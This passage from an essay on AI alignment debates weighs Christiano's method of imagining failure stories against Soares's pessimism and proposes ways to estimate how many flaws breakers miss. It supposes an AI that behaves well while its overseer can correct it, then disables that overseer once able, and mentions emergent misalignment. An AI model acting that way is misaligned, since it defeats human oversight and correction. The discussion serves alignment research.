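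Players can describe a failure without fully understanding it. In a footnote to his comment under Soares's post, Christiano suggests taking something people now know about good reasoning and imagining that they hadn't discovered it. For example, the players could suppose that nobody has invented probability theory but the AI has learned to use it, then ask whether their strategy would keep the AI honest even though its overseers can't see why its reasoning works. They can also suppose that the AI relies on a fact about mathematics or physics that no human knows. So the method doesn't automatically fail when an AI's thinking is "alien". But the players can't specify the unknown fact, and the danger might depend on what it is.

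It also matters whether a failure simply hasn't been described yet or is impossible for anyone to describe. Emergent misalignment is the first kind, because researchers described it easily once they had seen it. Such failures show that the breakers need more time, people or experiments. Only failures of the second kind would show that the method has a limit that extra effort can't remove.

Researchers could measure part of this by estimating how many flaws breakers miss. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams of breakers separately examine the same strategy. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of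 about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they probably missed about five.

The overlap between the flaws that different teams find can help estimate how many remain unfound only if the teams don't tend to miss the same ones. The overlap between the difficulties identified by ARC and Yudkowsky can't support such an estimate, because ARC had learned from the same earlier writing. Adding more similar teams wouldn't reveal flaws that people like them never think of.

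Experiments could measure how many failures the search misses. Before developers train a model, breakers could write down every failure they can think of and seal the list. Other researchers could then test the model and compare the failures they find with the list. If the list contained most of the serious failures, pessimists would have less reason to distrust the search. If it missed most of them, and giving the breakers more time didn't help, the search would in practice be unable to find the important failures. The worst result for Christiano's method would be a serious failure that researchers still couldn't turn into a test case after studying the model responsible. The next worst would be a strategy that survived years of attempts to break it and then failed for a reason nobody had considered. No strategy has yet survived long enough to test this.

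Some evidence that AI is dangerous would not support the pessimists in this dispute. Christiano told Alfour that he would find it compelling if an AI in a laboratory behaved well while its overseer could correct it, then disabled the overseer as soon as it was able to, without any failed attempts first. That result would be strong evidence of danger, but because Christiano described it in advance, it would also be a success for the practice of telling failure stories.

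It is harder to say what would change Soares's mind. A commenter under his post quoted a footnote from an earlier essay, in which Soares wrote that a model's success at answering moral questions would be very little evidence about how difficult alignment is. His belief in the sharp left turn could weaken if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence or saw AI pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, although he could only hope to recognise those thresholds when he saw them. He expected that people had already seen most of the evidence they would get in advance, and he acknowledged that this was inconvenient, because anyone who doubted him would probably keep doubting until it was too late.
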